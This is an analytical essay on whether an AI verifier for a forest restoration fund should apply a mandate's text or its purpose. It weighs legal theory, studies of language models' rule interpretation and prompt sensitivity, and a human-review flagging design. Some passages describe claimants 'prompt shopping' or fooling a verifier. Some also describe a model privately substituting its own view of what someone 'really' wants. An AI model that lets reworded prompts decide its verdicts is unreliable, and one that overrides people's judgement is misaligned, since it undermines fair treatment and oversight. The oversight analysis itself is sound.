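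Lawyers call the two approaches textualism and purposivism. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) defines textualism as determining meaning primarily from the written text, and purposivism as interpreting laws according to their goals, purposes and legislative context. Frederick Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) says the Hart–Fuller debate was, at a deeper level, about how formal law should be. For a fund, the question is whether it should sometimes pay for a bad site because its rules require it.

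### Rules and standards

Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while a standard's is decided afterwards, when somebody judges a case. "At least 20% canopy cover" is a rule, and "restores native forest" is a standard. The distinction doesn't depend on the amount of detail, since a fund could write a complex rule with different thresholds for 40 ecosystems.

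A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Suppose a fund needs a $210,000 study to write a good rule for what counts as native forest, then pays $20 to decide each case. Under a standard, it needs no study but pays an expert $300 per case. The rule saves $280 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 750 cases. If a language model could apply the standard for $25 per case, the rule would save only $5 per case and become cheaper only after 42,000 cases. AI could therefore remove much of the cost advantage of rules.

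Cheap computing is less of an answer to the other part of Kaplow's argument, that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A landowner chooses trees years before the verifier assesses them. The fund could let owners test their plans on the same model before planting, but an owner who wanted to do the minimum could then keep submitting plans until one passed.

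### The case for purpose

The main argument for judging a site by the mandate's purpose is that nobody can list every evasion in advance. If a fund excludes eucalyptus, an owner can plant acacia. If it excludes all exotic trees, the owner can plant rows of a single native species. If it requires five species, the owner can plant 96% of one and 1% of each of the others. The fund may need a new round of contracts to close each gap, while the owner can quickly find another. A verifier that is asked whether the site is native forest could reject all of these plantings the first time.

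A purpose test can also help honest owners. Kaplow notes that rules can include too much as well as too little, and so can a fund's threshold. Native woodland with 15% canopy cover fails a 20% test even if it is recovering well, and only a verifier who considers the purpose could accept it.

### The case for the letter

Landowners need to know what a fund will pay for. Suppose it offers $200 a year per hectare and restoring native forest costs the owner $150. The owner gains $50 if payment is certain, but expects to lose money once the risk that the verifier refuses payment exceeds 25%. Eucalyptus costs only $40, so planting it remains worthwhile until the risk reaches 80%. An unpredictable verifier could therefore discourage native restoration before it discouraged plantations. To avoid this, the verifier would have to be much more likely to refuse eucalyptus, and owners would have to know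 that.

Discretion also exposes decisions to bias and pressure. A minister who wants a payment can dispute a fund's purpose more easily than whether a measurement meets a threshold. A language model might resist some of this pressure. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent, but not on how sympathetically the case described the defendant. But whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions could still favour certain claimants.

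The strongest argument for applying a mandate literally may be that its purpose is often a compromise. Chile's subsidy law, for example, combined timber production with conservation. Governments that disagree about why forests matter can still agree on a numerical threshold. The sponsors of the Tropical Forest Forever Facility may care most about wildlife, while a forest country may care most about income. If a verifier rejected land above the agreed threshold because it had too few species, it would change the bargain in the sponsors' favour. This argument is weaker when a mandate states one specific aim, such as restoring native forest.

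*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article on the use of language models in law, also questions the models' authority. It argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that proponents have not explained what would make those words a legitimate legal interpretation. A fund can answer this more easily than a court can, because recipients can agree to the verifier when they sign the contract. That answer is less convincing if the recipient is a poor farmer with no other source of money.

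### How models weigh text against purpose

People use both a rule's text and its purpose to judge whether someone has broken it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the text had more influence. Moral purposes affected quick judgements, while people kept closer to the text in conditions that favoured analysis.

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested whether language models do the same. In one of their examples, a restaurant bans dogs so that pets will not disturb customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's text but not its purpose, while someone who brings a noisy pet parrot violates the purpose but not the text. The team asked 115 people and four models to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each person had broken the rule. Half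 of the cases were newly written, so the models could not have memorised them in training.

Both text and purpose influenced every model's ratings. In the new cases, violating the text raised ratings by about 2.6 to 3.5 points, and defeating the purpose by about 2.4 to 3.2. The difference was clearer in the older, published cases, where text also had more influence. The team then tested four newer models with different background instructions and a reversed rating scale. Text still influenced ratings more than purpose did, and the models' average ratings remained close to people's, with a median correlation of 0.91.

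A plantation that passes a canopy test resembles the parrot, because it complies with a rule's text but defeats its purpose. The models differed most noticeably on cases like this in a yes-or-no version of the experiment. Claude 3 Opus classified them as violations 18% of the time when the question included a reminder to answer within four seconds, and 24% of the time when it included an instruction to reflect for 15 seconds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 46% and 49%. Both models are old, and everyday bans on dogs or shoes are much simpler than a forest mandate. Still, the choice of model could determine whether a fund accepted most of its plantations or only about half.

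Nunes and colleagues also found that models' ratings varied less than people's. This could help a fund treat similar claims alike, but a model that misunderstood one type of forest would make the same mistake thousands of times. Officials would be more likely to disagree with each other, which would at least show that the case was difficult.

### Whether verdicts change with the wording

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that the US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. The question was whether a contractor's insurance, which covered landscaping, applied to a trampoline the contractor had installed in a family's garden.

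In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such answers are. They gave 15 models 138 insurance cases and phrased each question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the contractor was covered, "yes or no", then reversed the options or asked whether he was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-case pairs, the model gave each verdict at least once.

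This figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because some phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the contractor is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome phrasings, verdicts were unanimous for only a third of the combinations. GPT-4, the best of the models, gave the same verdict for at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 cases. With its best phrasing and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority human answer in 83% of cases, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time.

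Most of these models were small, and the team chose models with little training beyond the basics. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

Nunes and colleagues' more reassuring results are consistent with this, because their study averaged many ratings and left the central question mostly unchanged, whereas Purushothama and colleagues changed the question and examined individual verdicts. A landowner receives one verdict, so a model that is right on average could still give that owner an unfair one. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", or rewording the question until the model gives the desired answer. A fund should therefore settle the wording before it receives any claims and not let claimants write any part of the question.

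The surrounding rules can also affect a verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' judgements on a rule shown alone with their judgements on the same rule shown within a full set. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of rules, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes involved vague rules about style, such as "be creative", but the models also became more lenient about an instruction to respect the letter and spirit of what people ask.

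For a fund, leniency means more false acceptances. If a model reads a 60-page mandate and gives one overall verdict, it may miss a breach it would have caught if asked about that condition alone. It would be safer to ask about each condition separately, and then about the purpose.

Different models also read the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models apply 56 rules, and they disagreed about many of them. Most of the models usually preferred broad readings. Using only one model would hide such disagreements. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that a model's single answer to a contested term can conceal a choice between values. "Native forest" could be such a term, since people may disagree about whether it includes old plantings of native trees.

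### Instructions as evidence of intent

AI companies have to decide how literally their models should follow instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version also tells models to consider conversations, memories and other context when working out a person's intentions.

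According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that people did not anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If the model expects that the person might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them.

OpenAI limits the role of its own mission in a similar way. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company does not want models to autonomously pursue its mission of benefiting humanity. Models should use the preamble, which states that mission, only when the rules are ambiguous. A fund that copied this approach would let its verifier use the fund's stated purpose to interpret unclear terms, but not to override a clear threshold.

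The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's user can answer a question in seconds, while a fund's mandate may come from dozens of governments, which cannot answer as quickly. A verifier must also be fair to the claimant, not only faithful to the fund. Publishing such a document does not ensure that models follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

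Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious and so teach little about difficult cases. A fund that gives its verifier worked examples should choose difficult ones.

### A eucalyptus stand that claims to be native forest

Suppose a fund in southern Brazil has the stated aim of "restoring native forest". It pays $100 a year for each hectare of former pasture that has reached 20% canopy cover. A landowner claims $2,000 for 20 hectares with 60% canopy cover, all of it eucalyptus, a tree introduced from Australia.

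A verifier that applies the mandate's purpose refuses to pay for rows of an introduced tree, even if they meet the threshold, because they have not restored the forest that once grew there.

A textualist might also refuse, since "native" is part of the text, but that depends on where the word appears. If the fund pays for "native forest with at least 20% canopy cover", eucalyptus doesn't qualify. If "native" appears only in the preamble, the stand meets every condition for payment. The drafters could settle this case by moving "native" into the payment conditions, and should do so before asking an AI to guess what they meant.

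Better drafting would not settle every case. In the table, the mandate's aim still appears only in the preamble, and the last column shows what would happen if the AI could only refer doubtful cases to people.

| Site | Threshold alone | Purpose | AI may only flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed native trees, 60% canopy | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Eucalyptus alone, 60% canopy | Pay | Refuse | People decide |
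| Eucalyptus shading young native trees, 60% canopy | Pay | Depends on the owner's plans | People decide |
| Native regrowth, 15% canopy | Refuse | Probably pay | People decide |

The third site is the most difficult because the answer depends on the owner's plans. The stand may be a sensible step towards native forest if the owner will fell the eucalyptus in two years and leave the native trees to grow, but it is an ordinary plantation if the owner will clear everything and replant. These plans aren't visible in an image, so a language model can't tell which case it is without reliable evidence of what the owner intends.

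If the eucalyptus owner planted six years ago after reading that the fund required only 20% canopy cover, a refusal now would punish someone for relying on the published rule. The fund should probably honour the current contract and exclude eucalyptus from the next one. If the original contract had clearly stated that plantings must also serve the fund's purpose, the owner would have much less reason to complain.

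### Letting the AI flag cases but not decide them

A middle course is to let the threshold decide ordinary cases and have the AI only flag doubtful ones for human review. The AI would give its reasons, and the owner could appeal if the reviewers refused payment.

Suppose 1,000 claims pass the threshold, of which 100 are false acceptances. The AI flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 good claims. Having people review the 125 flagged claims at $200 each costs $25,000, compared with $200,000 for reviewing all 1,000. If the reviewers decide every flagged case correctly, the fund pays 920 claims, of which only 20 (2%) are false acceptances, down from 10%. If the AI could refuse payment itself, 45 honest owners would not be paid.

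This arrangement also limits the harm from a bad model. If an owner fools the AI into raising no flag, the threshold still applies, so the fund does no worse on that claim than it would without the AI. Too many flags would be a more serious problem, because honest owners would wait longer and reviewers might start approving cases without reading them.

A fund can choose which cases to flag for human review by asking the model the same question in several ways and looking for disagreement. GPT-4's nine answers were unanimous in only five of Purushothama and colleagues' 138 cases, so flagging every disagreement would be useless with a model this unstable. But if the fund flagged only cases in which at least three of the nine answers differed from the majority, people would review 13 cases, or 9%. The fund could also flag cases on which different models disagreed.

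Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. In one insurance case, paint leaked through the floor from a cracked bathtub. GPT-4 strongly favoured calling this a covered "escape of water", but only 17% of people agreed. A fund should therefore test its flagging method on sites that experts have already judged. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), by OpenAI staff, describes a similar check on an AI grader, in which people review the cases where it disagrees with human labels.

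Each flag should name the condition or aim in doubt and give the evidence, such as "evenly spaced rows; no native species in the planting record". The owner can then respond with a corrected species list or ask for a visit. Reviewers should not rely on the AI's explanation alone. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of models' written reasoning and found that it tended to focus on a rule's text even when only the purpose was at issue.

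The mandate must also state whether reviewers may refuse a claim that passes the threshold. If they may not, flagging the eucalyptus has no effect until the fund changes its rules. Allowing refusals will bring back some of the uncertainty and pressure described earlier, though for 125 claims instead of 1,000. The fund could limit this by requiring reviewers to approve payment unless they can show that a site clearly defeats the stated aim. It should also publish their decisions, so that other owners know what to expect after the first ruling on eucalyptus.

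Reviews need a deadline as well. Automatic approval after a delay, as in Chile, would let bad claims through, but automatic refusal would be worse for honest owners. The fund could instead set the disputed money aside and hire more reviewers if the backlog grew.

Someone other than the first reviewer should hear the appeal. If the dispute is about what is growing on the site, the fund should pay for a visit, because many small farmers could not afford their own expert.

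Appeals will reveal only wrongful refusals, because an owner who receives money for a plantation will not complain. Reviewers who hear only from people they refused may gradually become too lenient. The fund's random audits should therefore include claims that the AI did not flag. In the example, 20 of the 875 unflagged claims were false acceptances, so a random sample of 100 unflagged claims would include about two.
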